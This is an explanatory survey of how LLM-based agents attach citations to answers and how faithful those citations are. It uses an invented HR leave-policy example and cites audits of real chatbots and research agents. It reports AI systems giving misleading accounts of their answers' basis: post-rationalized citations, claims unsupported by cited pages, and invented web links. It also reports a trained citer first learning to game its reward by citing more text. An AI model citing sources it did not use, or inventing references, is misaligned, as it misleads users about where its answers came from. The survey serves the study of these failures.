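# Explaining the Answers of LLM-Based Agents: From Cited Sources to Self-Explanations

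## What could it mean to explain an agent's answer?

In current artificial intelligence, an agent is a large language model (LLM) that can search the web, open files, query a database or run code, and use the results in its next step. Developers have built agents for medicine, trading, flight operations and programming, and agents can also answer employees' questions about company rules. People who act on such answers usually want to know why the agent gave them. Two research communities have worked on this. Researchers in explainable AI study why a model produced a given output, while some in natural language processing study whether a text supports a claim. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that both communities call their subject "attribution", although their techniques have little in common.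 The shared term makes it easy to mistake one kind of evidence for the other.

### From question to answer

A language model on its own generates text from its context, which is all the text available to it: the developer's instructions, the user's question, any documents, and the words it has already produced. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The loop also needs ordinary computer code around the model, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call the harness in *Agentic Large Language Models*. Suppose the model writes a request to search for "annual leave carry-over". The harness detects the request, runs the search, adds the results to the context and calls the model again. The loop repeats until the model writes an answer instead of another request.

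*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes an early, simple agent that could take three actions on Wikipedia. "Search" returned the first five sentences of an article, "lookup" returned the next sentence containing a chosen phrase, and "finish" submitted the answer. Between actions, the model wrote short "thoughts", such as a plan for the next search or a date from the last result. These thoughts had no effect on the outside world, but they stayed in the model's context and could influence everything it wrote afterwards.

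Fetching text and placing it in the context before the model answers is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the term for a system with two kinds of memory. One was an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. The other was a language model of 400 million parameters, whose trained weights held whatever it had retained from its training text. A retriever turned the question *x* and each passage *z* into lists of numbers (vectors) and picked the *k* passages whose vectors best matched the question's. In one of the system's two variants, the probability of an answer *y* was then roughly

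$$p(y|x) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z|x)\, p_\theta(y|x,z)$$

The first factor is the weight that the retriever gives a passage, and the second is the probability that the model writes *y* given that passage. Pipelines like those van Duijn and colleagues describe put the selected passages into the context together instead of summing over them. The model's weights, θ, appear in every term of the formula, and in these pipelines too, a passage affects the answer through a model that already holds a good deal of information. What a model can produce from its weights, without any retrieved passage, is its parametric knowledge.

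The simplest RAG systems retrieve once, before the model writes anything. An agent can also search while it works, look at the results and search again. Anthropic describes systems that do both.

### A question about leave

Take an invented case. An employee with 14 months of service asks her company's HR agent whether she can carry unused leave over into next year. The agent runs a search and retrieves three documents:

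- P1, the current policy, which allows up to 5 days of carry-over after 12 months of service;
- P2, a superseded policy, which allows none;
- P3, a staff FAQ that repeats the 5-day rule.

It answers: "Yes, up to 5 days [P3]".

The old policy turns up in the results because it matches the question almost as well as the new one. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy document whose figure changes from 30 days to 60, and explains that a retriever with no information about dates cannot tell the two versions apart. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) describes a more serious version of the problem. Someone asks whether a drug approval is still valid, and the search returns the approval but misses the recall notice because the notice uses different vocabulary, whereas the HR agent's search did at least return P1.

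### Four questions in one

"Why did it say that?" can be a request for at least four different things.

The employee probably wants to know what supports the answer. Support is a relation between a statement and a document, and it does not depend on the agent. Worledge and colleagues formalize this as a function that takes a statement and a source and returns 1 if the source corroborates the statement and 0 if it does not. P1 would support the same answer just as well if another model or a clerk in the HR office had given it.

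Where the content came from is harder to establish. P1 and P3 both give the figure of 5 days, so the agent could have taken it from either. It is also a common figure for a leave policy, so the model might have produced it from its weights without using any document. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer, the system that Lewis and colleagues built still got 11.8% of answers right on one standard question set. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports a much larger effect in recent agents, on four benchmarks meant to test searching. With every search tool switched off and four attempts allowed per question, the agents still solved between 20.4% and 62.0% of the questions, with an average of 38.9% across 24 pairings of model and benchmark. Success without tools shows that a page in the search results need not be where the answer came from. *LiveBrowseComp* acknowledges that such success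 does not prove that a model had memorised the answer. It also does not establish what the same agent relies on when the tools are on.

The causes of an answer include more than the sources of its content. An instruction to reply in one line and cite one source contains no facts about leave, but it could be why the agent cited only P3 and left out the 12-month condition. The order of the passages or the wording of the question might also matter. A counterfactual test checks for such causes by changing one thing in the input and running the model again to see whether the answer changes. Worledge and colleagues define their second kind of attribution, contributive attribution, by a similar comparison on training data, asking how the output would differ if the model had never trained on a given source. Unlike their first kind, this one is defined in terms of the model, because two models can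 produce the same sentence in different ways. A model can even answer from its weights and then look for a passage that fits, which *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls post-rationalization.

An explanation can also cover the steps the agent took to reach its answer. For the leave question, the log contains only a query, three documents and an answer. Other runs take many steps, and Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Features to Actions* that the explanation must then cover the whole trajectory of states, actions and observations, since success or failure depends on the sequence. In *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026) turn such logs into plain-language accounts for end users. They state that their method does not assess whether the final answer is correct.

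A log of the leave case would show that the search returned P2, but not whether P2 affected the answer. Yao and colleagues were more hopeful in 2022, writing that people can readily distinguish a model's internal knowledge from information it gets from the environment. A reader of a ReAct log can see which sentences came from Wikipedia, but can't tell whether the model needed them. The *LiveBrowseComp* results suggest that for a fair share of questions, the model would not have needed them.

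These differences matter in practice. Knowing that P1 supports the answer is enough for the employee to plan her leave, but it is little use to an engineer who learns a week later that the agent has told a colleague the opposite. Worledge and colleagues make the same complaint about citation methods in general, which can expose a false statement but offer little help in correcting the model that produced it.

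### Sources that a reader can check

People sometimes call the document behind an answer a "ground-truth source", meaning a document outside the model that a reader can open and compare with the answer. The document may itself be wrong. Wallat and colleagues note that a wrong answer can carry a correct citation when the model accurately repeats false information from a document. Had the HR agent replied "No [P2]", the citation would have passed any check of whether the source supports the statement, and the employee would have lost her leave because of a rule no longer in force. The FAQ, P3, is only a copy of P1, so if the company changes P1 next year and forgets to update the FAQ, answers citing P3 will still look well supported.

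Outdated documents can also make a model do worse than it would with no documents. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026) reports that adding an outdated document overturned some answers that a model had gotten right without retrieval. This happened even under neutral conditions, and an explicit instruction to follow the documents strengthened the effect. A further experiment tested whether models relied on a document less once it was out of date. It used 50 verified cases in which the facts had changed, kept the old document fixed, and varied only the date to which the question applied. The answer keys used for grading can also become outdated. Yao and colleagues found outdated answers in HotpotQA, the Wikipedia-based question set on which they tested ReAct.

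### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose the employee asks for an explanation in words. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities, either of which such an explanation can have without the other. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that led the model to its output.

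Suppose an engineer reruns the agent on the leave case several times, each time with one document missing. The answer stays the same without P1, the current policy, but changes to "No" without P3, the FAQ. This suggests that the answer depended on the FAQ and not on the current policy. The explanation "The current policy allows 5 days after 12 months, and you have 14 months" is convincing and describes the policy correctly, but it is unfaithful because the agent would have given the same answer without that policy. The explanation "The answer followed the FAQ, and without the FAQ it would have been no" is faithful as far as this test can show, but few employees would find it a convincing reason to think they were entitled to the leave.

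Neither a faithful explanation nor a convincing one guarantees a correct answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* that an explanation can faithfully reflect the bad reasoning behind a wrong answer. Jacovi and Goldberg consider an explanation dangerous when it is convincing but unfaithful. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasons.

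It follows, Jacovi and Goldberg argue, that asking people whether an explanation seems good cannot measure its faithfulness. Human raters cannot see the process inside the model, and if they could, they would not need the explanation. Checking whether explanations help people perform better does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would perform better with it because the more sensible-looking highlights would appear with the right answers, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

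Tests of faithfulness therefore have to work on the model, and Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions underneath the existing ones:

- two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way;
- a model decides similarly on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar;
- some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

The engineer's experiment with the missing documents relies on the last of these. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models break all three. The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, removing a comma can change an answer, and a model may disregard the altered input and answer from parametric knowledge. These problems are good reasons to repeat every test and to vary irrelevant details as a control, but weaker reasons to stop testing, since explanations could then be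 judged only by their plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg did not expect perfect faithfulness, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes and so loses information. They proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, which may vary by model, task or input.

### The range of techniques

The available techniques cover the four questions unevenly. Citations are meant to show what supports an answer, and a reader or a second model can check each cited passage against the sentence it accompanies. Running the agent without its search tools gives a rough indication of how much could have come from the weights. Context attribution removes or alters parts of the context and measures how the answer changes, which addresses cause without asking the model anything. A trace, the system's log of queries, tool calls and results, covers what the agent did. Chain of thought, the reasoning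 a model writes before its final answer, appears to show what caused the answer, but Chaduvula and colleagues caution that it is the model's own report and can diverge from what drove its behaviour. Other methods examine the computations inside the model directly, which takes access and expertise that most users lack. Users can also ask the agent for a self-explanation, its own account of its answer. A self-explanation can respond to any of the four questions in fluent prose. Herrewijnen and colleagues see practical uses for such accounts but still call them "highly plausible, questionably faithful".

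## How does an agent attach sources to its answer?

The HR agent ended its answer with "[P3]". Developers can make an agent produce such a marker in several ways, and the finished answer rarely shows which one they used. The designs differ mainly in when the system picks the source, and most pick it after the sentence is written. A document can shape a sentence only if the model has it in context while writing.

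### Citing after the answer

In the simplest design, the model answers from its weights and the system looks for support afterwards. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a set of test questions with automatic scoring for cited answers, and used it to test this design. ChatGPT answered from the question alone, then a retriever compared each sentence with 100 passages and attached the closest match. On ambiguous factual questions, these answers contained 38.3% of the expected facts, nearly as many as the 40.4% when the same model was given five passages and cited them as it wrote. But the attached passages fully supported only 26.7% of sentences, compared with 73.6% when the model cited as it wrote. The model had often written something correct that resembled none of the passages.

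If the HR agent had worked this way, it would have written "Yes, up to 5 days" before searching. The retriever might then have found P1 or P3, which both support the answer, but the agent could not have used them to write it.

In another design, the model reads the retrieved passages P1, P2 and P3 and writes an answer without markers, and a separate step then matches each sentence to a passage. The passages may well have shaped the answer, but the matching step can use only the finished sentence. Since P1 and P3 contain the same rule, the choice between them would depend on wording. In the version that Wallat and colleagues describe, the second step runs a new search, so it can cite a document that the model never saw. They call the citations from both designs unfaithful "by design". Such a citation may happen to name the document that the model used, but it isn't a record of that use. *C²-Cite*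 (2026) describes other second-step methods that do examine the model, tracing sources through its hidden states or attention patterns, which are numbers it computes as it writes.

Late citation is attractive in practice because the second pass can work on the whole answer at once. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared late citation with citing while writing on four datasets. Human assessors found every claim properly backed in 78% of answers with late citations, against 69% of answers cited during writing. The automatic scores are harder to interpret. On one fact-checking dataset, citing while writing scored 94% on a measure that includes recall but only 27% on coverage, although the paper defines recall and coverage in almost the same terms.

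*On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) came to the opposite conclusion. It removed the citations that models had written and added new ones wherever a sentence and a passage were similar enough. This helped only models that were already bad at citing. The way it added citations probably explains much of the disagreement, since a similarity threshold alone is much cruder than the repeated retrieval and checking in the strongest late method that Saxena and colleagues tested.

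### Citing while writing

In the most familiar design, the developer's code labels each passage and the model writes the labels into its answer. For the leave question, a prompt in the style of those that Gao and colleagues and OpenAI have published might look like this:

```
Answer the employee's question using only the documents below.
Some may be irrelevant or out of date.
After each factual sentence, give the ID of the document that
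supports it, like this: [P1].
Cite as few documents as needed to support the sentence, and
never more than three.
Use only the IDs listed here.
If documents conflict, cite both sides and describe the conflict.
If no document answers the question, say so.
```

[P1] Leave policy, January 2026. After 12 months of service,
employees may carry over up to 5 days of unused leave.
[P2] Leave policy, January 2023. Unused leave expires on
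31 December.
[P3] Staff FAQ. Can I carry over leave? Yes, up to 5 days.

Question: I have worked here for 14 months. Can I carry unused
leave over into next year?
```

The limit of three documents comes from ALCE, and the rules about invented IDs and conflicting sources come from OpenAI's guide. The guide also lists timestamps as useful information, and here the dates are the only clue that P1 has replaced P2. In a real product, the markers usually contain unusual characters so that ordinary code can find them and turn them into links. OpenAI recommends markers similar to those its models were trained on, because unfamiliar formats cause errors, especially when the model's reasoning is limited. It suggests paragraph-sized blocks as the default unit to cite. A citation to a whole handbook is imprecise, and exact line ranges are harder for the model to get right.

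The citation rules in this prompt require the model to cite a document that supports its claim, but not to name the document it used. A model would still have followed these rules if it had taken the 5-day figure from its weights and then cited P1 because P1 matched that figure.

The order of writing leaves room for this. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, set it out as two steps. With documents *C*, question *Q*, statements *r* and citations *e*, the model first draws a statement and then a citation for it:

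$$r_i \sim p(\cdot \mid C, Q, r_1, e_1, \ldots, r_{i-1}, e_{i-1})$$

$$e_i \sim p(\cdot \mid C, Q, r_1, e_1, \ldots, r_{i-1}, e_{i-1}, r_i)$$

The second line differs from the first only because it also takes the new statement, *rᵢ*, as input. So the model writes even an inline marker after the sentence it supports. Because the same model writes both the statement and the marker, with the documents in context each time, the marker may reflect what the model drew on, which is an advantage over a separate matching step. Wallat and colleagues accept that possibility but stress that it isn't guaranteed.

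Cohere's *Citations for tool use (function calling)* describes two modes for adding citations. In the default "accurate" mode, the model finishes its answer and then adds citations. "Accurate" here refers to how well the citations line up with the answer's text. In "fast" mode, the model cites inline as it writes, which the documentation describes as providing citations "at the exact moment the model uses a particular piece of external context". However, the timing of a citation can't establish that the model used the source at that moment.

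### Choosing the evidence first

A developer can also reverse the order by having one step select the relevant spans and a later step write from those spans alone. Gao and colleagues tested a similar method, in which ChatGPT either extracted a useful span from each passage or rejected the passage as irrelevant. To save space, the spans replaced the full text in the context, so that the model could draw on ten passages instead of five. The share of expected facts in the answers rose slightly, from 40.4% to 41.4%, but the share of fully supported sentences fell from 73.6% to 65.3%. Gao and colleagues attribute this drop to information lost in shortening the passages.

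This order gives firmer evidence of the answer's origin because it limits what the answering model receives. If the first step passes on only the sentence from P1, the model that writes the answer does not receive P2 or P3. The content must then have come from that sentence, the prompt or the model's weights, which remain a possible source even if the prompt strictly forbids outside knowledge. Post-rationalization can also happen earlier, during selection. A selecting model already biased toward a 5-day rule may keep the sentence that agrees with it and discard P2.

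### Quotations with positions

A reader who sees "[P3]" still has to find the right sentence in the FAQ. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) presents GopherCite, a DeepMind model that quotes the sentence itself. The model writes a claim, then a document title, then a quotation. During the quotation, the software allows only words that continue an exact passage of the document, so the model cannot misquote it.

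Anthropic's *Citations* describes a current system that splits documents into sentences and has the model write short codes as it answers. Software then replaces each code with a passage copied from the document and the passage's position, given as character numbers for plain text and page numbers for PDFs. For a document that reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue.", the system returns the claim about grass with the first sentence and the character range 0 to 20.

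In Google's search tool, by contrast, the start and end numbers mark a stretch of the model's own answer, which the tool links to a web address. Google's sample code prints that stretch under the label "Cited text", so a reader could easily mistake it for a quotation from the linked page.

An exact quotation proves that the words are in the document, but not that they led to the claim. GopherCite writes the claim before the quotation, and Menick and colleagues say their method does not try to guarantee this kind of faithfulness. In Anthropic's format, developers can attach a title and a note to each document, which the model reads but cannot cite. If a note reading "replaced in January" made the agent disregard P2, the citations could not show that.

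### Training models to cite

Prompting a model to cite sources depends on the model already citing reasonably well. In 2022, DeepMind had to teach its 280-billion-parameter model Gopher to cite almost from scratch. Menick and colleagues prompted it for tens of thousands of answers with quotations, had contractors pick out the good ones, and briefly trained the model on about 5,000 of them. Contractors then compared pairs of answers, judging whether each was a reasonable reply and whether the quotation was enough to verify it. Their judgments were used to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and reinforcement learning then adjusted the citing model, called GopherCite, to earn higher scores. On a set of factual questions, human raters found 80% of its answers both reasonable and supported. The figure rose to 90% when the system declined to answer the third of questions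 where its confidence was lowest. The raters saw only the text, so they could not reward a quotation for having influenced the answer.

ALCE, a benchmark from 2023, scores citations with a model that checks whether a passage implies a sentence. Gao and colleagues did not use this model for training, but they used it to pick the best-cited of four sampled answers, which raised the share of supported sentences from 73.6% to 84.8%. On the answers that human raters also checked, the share rose from 75.3% to 83.9% according to the model, but only from 74.7% to 79.3% according to the raters. Some of the measured gain therefore came from picking answers that the model overrated. The benchmark is now commonly used, and *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) counted nine studies that reused it.

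SelfCite brings cause into the reward. Let *E* be the cited sentences and *C* \ *E* the context without them. The reward for a citation is

$$\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

The reward is high when the model would still write the statement *r* given only the cited text, and would probably not write it without that text. Suppose that in the engineer's reruns of the leave case, the model gives its "Yes" sentence a probability of 0.9 with P1 or P3 alone, 0.8 when only P1 is missing and 0.1 when only P3 is missing. Citing P3 scores log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, while citing P1 scores log(0.9/0.8), or about 0.1. The reward therefore favours the FAQ (P3), which the model relied on, over the policy (P1), which is the better authority. If the model would write the sentence whatever it had read, every candidate scores close to zero and the reward cannot separate them.

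Chuang and colleagues first used this reward to choose among ten sampled citations for each statement. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 2,000 pairs of documents and questions to prefer the chosen citations over its original ones. The chosen citations tended to be slightly longer, and the model at first learned to cite more text instead of better text. This lowered its citation score on one question set from 64.1 to 60.5. They fixed this by padding the shorter original citations with random nearby sentences, and the score rose to 71.5. Across all five datasets, training and sampling together raised the average score from 73.8 to 79.1.

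Those scores come from GPT-4o, which judged whether the cited text supported each statement. SelfCite's headline result therefore measures support, although its training targets influence. The responses in each training pair differ only in their citations, so the model learns to choose sources for sentences it would have written anyway. *C²-Cite* likewise has the model write its citation markers in a single pass. It trains the model to link each marker more closely to the meaning of the content it refers to, so that good citation depends less on how well the model follows a format in the prompt.

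### When the agent runs its own searches

In the systems described so far, the documents are mostly available before the model starts to write, but a web agent decides what to look for. With OpenAI's search tool, it can run a query, open a page or find text within a page. The API can return every URL the model consulted, and this list is often longer than the list of citations. A page that changed what the agent looked for may therefore not appear in the answer.

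Early attempts at searching mid-answer went badly. When Gao and colleagues let ChatGPT search as it wrote, showing it one passage at a time, the share of supported sentences dropped to 58.3%, from 73.6% with all the passages supplied at the start. The model had trouble writing detailed questions before it had seen any passages. Today's agents are much better at searching, but they choose their own queries, which makes the designs harder to tell apart. An agent that assumes a 5-day rule and searches for "5 days leave carry-over" is looking for support for an answer it already has. If it finds P3 and then writes its reply with an inline marker, the result looks exactly like an answer drawn from P3. The *LiveBrowseComp* results suggest that agents often have an answer before they search.

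Citations also seem to become less reliable as an agent reads more. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with web links and used a language model to check the claims against the linked pages. In a further experiment, they raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150. The share of claims that the linked page supported fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although more than 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues suspect information overload. Their scoring may exaggerate the fall, because it treats a link at the end of a passage as the source for every unlinked sentence before it, even those the link wasn't meant to support. But both models were scored the same way, and GPT-5.4's share fell by nearly three times as many percentage points as Claude Opus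 4.6's.

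## Do the cited sources support what the agent says?

A citation is correct if the source supports the statement next to it, whether or not the agent used that source. Researchers have checked citation correctness on a large scale in real chat histories and in laboratory tests, but their similar-looking scores measure different things.

### Recall and precision

Citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that get full support from the sources cited for them. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute support. Suppose the HR agent gives a longer answer to the leave question:

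- You can carry over up to 5 days of unused leave [P1][P3].
- This applies after 12 months of service [P1].
- Under the 2023 policy, unused leave expired on 31 December [P2].
- You must take the days you carry over by the end of March [P3].

The documents support the first three claims, but the FAQ (P3) does not mention March. Four claims need a source, and three have full support. The agent attached five citations, and four of them contribute:

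$$\text{recall} = \frac{3}{4} = 0.75 \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{4}{5} = 0.8$$

The two scores respond to different mistakes. Removing [P3] from the last claim would raise precision to 1 but leave recall at 0.75, because the claim about March would still lack a source. Citing all three documents after every claim would leave recall unchanged and lower precision to 4 out of 12.

Researchers also need to define "contributes". In ALCE, Gao and colleagues reject a citation if it cannot support the sentence alone and the other citations support the sentence just as well without it. Under this rule, P1 and P3 both count for the first claim, although either alone would be enough. Two documents that each support half of a sentence also both count. But ALCE gives no precision credit to any citation on a sentence that lacks full support, so a more generous rule would give the same answer a higher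 score.

Neither score measures what an answer leaves out. The agent's original reply, "Yes, up to 5 days [P3]", scores 1 on both measures even though it omits the 12-month condition.

### How a judge model checks support

People can do this checking, but an audit may involve thousands of claims, so most studies use a second language model, known as a judge. In a simple version described in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025), GPT-4o received one sentence and the passage it cited, and returned one of three labels without an explanation. "Full support" meant that the passage backed all the information in the sentence, "partial support" only some of it, and "no support" none of it. People also labelled sentences, either from scratch or after seeing GPT-4o's label. Agreement after seeing the label is weaker evidence that GPT-4o is right, since the label may sway the person.

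Evaluating a long research report requires choosing which claims to check. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) reports that human experts and a judge model chose different claims, which made their verdicts hard to compare. In a follow-up that matched the two procedures more closely, researchers and the judge reached the same verdict in 69% of cases when deciding if a claim had full support, and in 75% when deciding if an individual citation backed its claim. In 85% of the discrepancies, the judge found full support where the researcher did not. When one system whose claims were hard to interpret was excluded, agreement rose to 75% and 81%, respectively.

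Judges do better on short, clean material. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a judge on 70 clinical claims, each paired with a word-for-word quotation from a source. The judge agreed with one human annotator on 91.4% of the pairs and with the other on 88.6%, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 91.4%. In this test, the judge was stricter than the annotator in every disagreement. Comparing a claim with a quotation is much quicker than comparing it with a whole web page, which probably explains some of the contrast. A judge's accuracy on one kind of text is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another, and scores for long reports may well be too high.

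### Support in real conversations

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) audited answers that people had received in everyday use. They recruited 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, who requested their chat histories under European data protection law and donated them. The 171,264 donated conversations came from models including GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and DeepSeek's chat and reasoning models. More than 42,000 ChatGPT exchanges involved a web search, compared with roughly 1,700 to 3,000 on each of the other platforms. The team also ran 1,000 of the ChatGPT users' prompts through GPT-5.3-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

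A judge model split the answers into individual claims. For each claim, it looked for support on the page cited right after the claim, then on the other pages cited in the answer, and then on pages that the search returned but the answer did not cite.

The citation beside a claim supported it in 30–46% of cases, depending on the platform and setting. Another substantial share of claims was supported only by a link elsewhere in the answer. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, another 14–53% were supported only by a page that the agent retrieved but never cited. For at least 15–20% of claims, the judge found no support in any of these places.

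Some links are missing because some products cite few sources. Grok's answers in the donated chats had 0.7 links on average, although its searches returned about 41 pages per question. Such an answer may contain few false claims, but the reader can't trace them to a source.

Amani and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini, with web search available, rate how factual the claims were on a five-point scale. These are the average ratings for the donated chats:

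| Where the judge found support | ChatGPT | Claude | Grok | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation next to the claim | 3.47 | 3.92 | 4.40 | 4.17 |
| Another citation in the answer | 3.35 | 3.53 | 4.35 | 4.31 |
| Page retrieved but not cited | 3.33 | 3.64 | 4.26 | 4.16 |
| Nowhere | 2.84 | 3.31 | 3.40 | 3.92 |

Claims without support score lowest on every platform, although the estimate for Claude is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2.51 to 4.20. The scores in the other three rows are close together, so accuracy seems to depend much more on whether any retrieved page supports the claim than on whether the agent cited that page in the right place. The scores can't be used to rank the platforms, because their users asked different questions. With identical prompts, claims without support again scored lowest, at 2.60 for GPT-5.3-chat, 2.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.86 for Grok-4.3.

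The method may exaggerate the gap. GPT-4o-mini looked for evidence on the web, which favored claims that an earlier web search had already confirmed. The boundaries between the rows are also uncertain. The support judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators 93% of the time, but on only 30 examples, and the annotators agreed with one another just 78% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.17. Kappa can be low when nearly every example deserves the same label, but then a judge that always gave that label would also reach a high agreement rate.

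Amani and colleagues suggest that the claims in the bottom row may come from the model's parametric knowledge. The row could also include claims whose supporting page the researchers' software failed to download, and claims that the judge misread.

### Working links, unsupported claims

The sharp fall in supported claims as agents made more tool calls was one result of a larger test by Onweller and colleagues. They gave 14 models 130 questions from DeepResearch Bench, a set of long research tasks, and BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts. Software checked whether each link worked, and a judge model separately assessed whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence that cited it.

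| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
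| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Most of these models link to pages that look fine at a glance, so a reader has to compare the page with the sentence citing it to notice a problem. Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5.2. The three open-source models (Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B) produced a cited report for only 17–40% of questions, so their scores are based on less evidence.

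The decline with more tool calls differed between the two models tested. GPT-5.4 fell to 46% as the limit rose from 2 calls to 10, which accounted for more than half of its total decline. It then declined slowly to 37% at 100 calls and fell sharply again at 150. Claude Opus 4.6 declined gradually, to 74% at 10 calls and 61% at 50. Onweller and colleagues give no margins of error, which matters most for GPT-5.4's sudden fall at 150 calls.

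The low scores may partly reflect the scoring. The judge compared each sentence with one page at a time, so a sentence that combined facts from two pages could fail against both, although ALCE's recall measure would count it as supported. Agents that read more pages have more to combine, which could account for some of the decline. The judge also gave the same zero when the page contradicted a fact, when the page did not mention it and when the judge was unsure, so a score of 48% does not mean that the pages contradicted the other 52% of sentences.

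The judge may also have missed evidence on long pages. For the topic check, it saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page. Onweller and colleagues, who work at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, do not say whether they applied the same limit to the fact check. If they did, the judge would have marked a correct figure from the middle of a long government report as unsupported. They reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's decisions by hand to calibrate it, but they report no agreement rate. The gap between working links and supported facts is large enough that it would remain even if the judge made many errors, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

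The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that in a separate audit of news answers, Forum AI found that those with the "strongest-looking citations" were the most likely to contain buried factual errors. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes 12,542 answers from four chatbots and puts the chance of a material flaw in an answer about the US midterm elections at 90%. That figure combines factual errors, partisan slant and citations to foreign state-controlled media, so it doesn't measure how often the citations failed.

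### Links to pages that never existed

A model can also cite a web address that doesn't work. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten older systems on DeepResearch Bench. When a link failed, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages. If they found a copy, they classed the page as real but now offline, and otherwise they classed the address as invented.

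Between 5% and 18% of links failed, and by this test between 3% and 13% were invented. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's deep research agent had the lowest rates of invented links, at 3.0–3.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash with ordinary search came next, at just under 5%, followed by GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their smaller versions at 5–9%. Google's deep research agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the highest rate, at 13.3%, even though it scored among the highest for report quality on the same benchmark.

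Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent a larger share of their links than models with ordinary search do, 10.7% against 4.8%. But they tested only two deep research agents, and nearly three-quarters of the links from those two came from Google's. OpenAI's agent invented a smaller share than six of the eight ordinary systems, so the difference may reflect Google's agent more than deep research in general.

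Whether a dead link's page ever existed can hint at how the system produced the link. A search engine with an out-of-date index could return a page that has since disappeared, but it is unlikely to return one that never existed. About two-thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent pointed to pages that had once existed, whereas all those from the GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models were apparently invented.

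The share of links that fail also varies by subject. On 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields, 9.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's links failed, ranging from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. The overall rates were 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Amani and colleagues found far fewer invented links in their donated chats, at most 2.0% of the cited search results on every platform. Part of the difference comes from the definitions. They counted an address as invented only if the website explicitly reported that the page did not exist and the archive had no copy, and they classed timeouts and server errors as unknown. Rao and colleagues counted most of those errors as failures. They describe their rates of invention as a lower bound, but a real page that the archive had never saved would also count as invented, which pushes the rate up.

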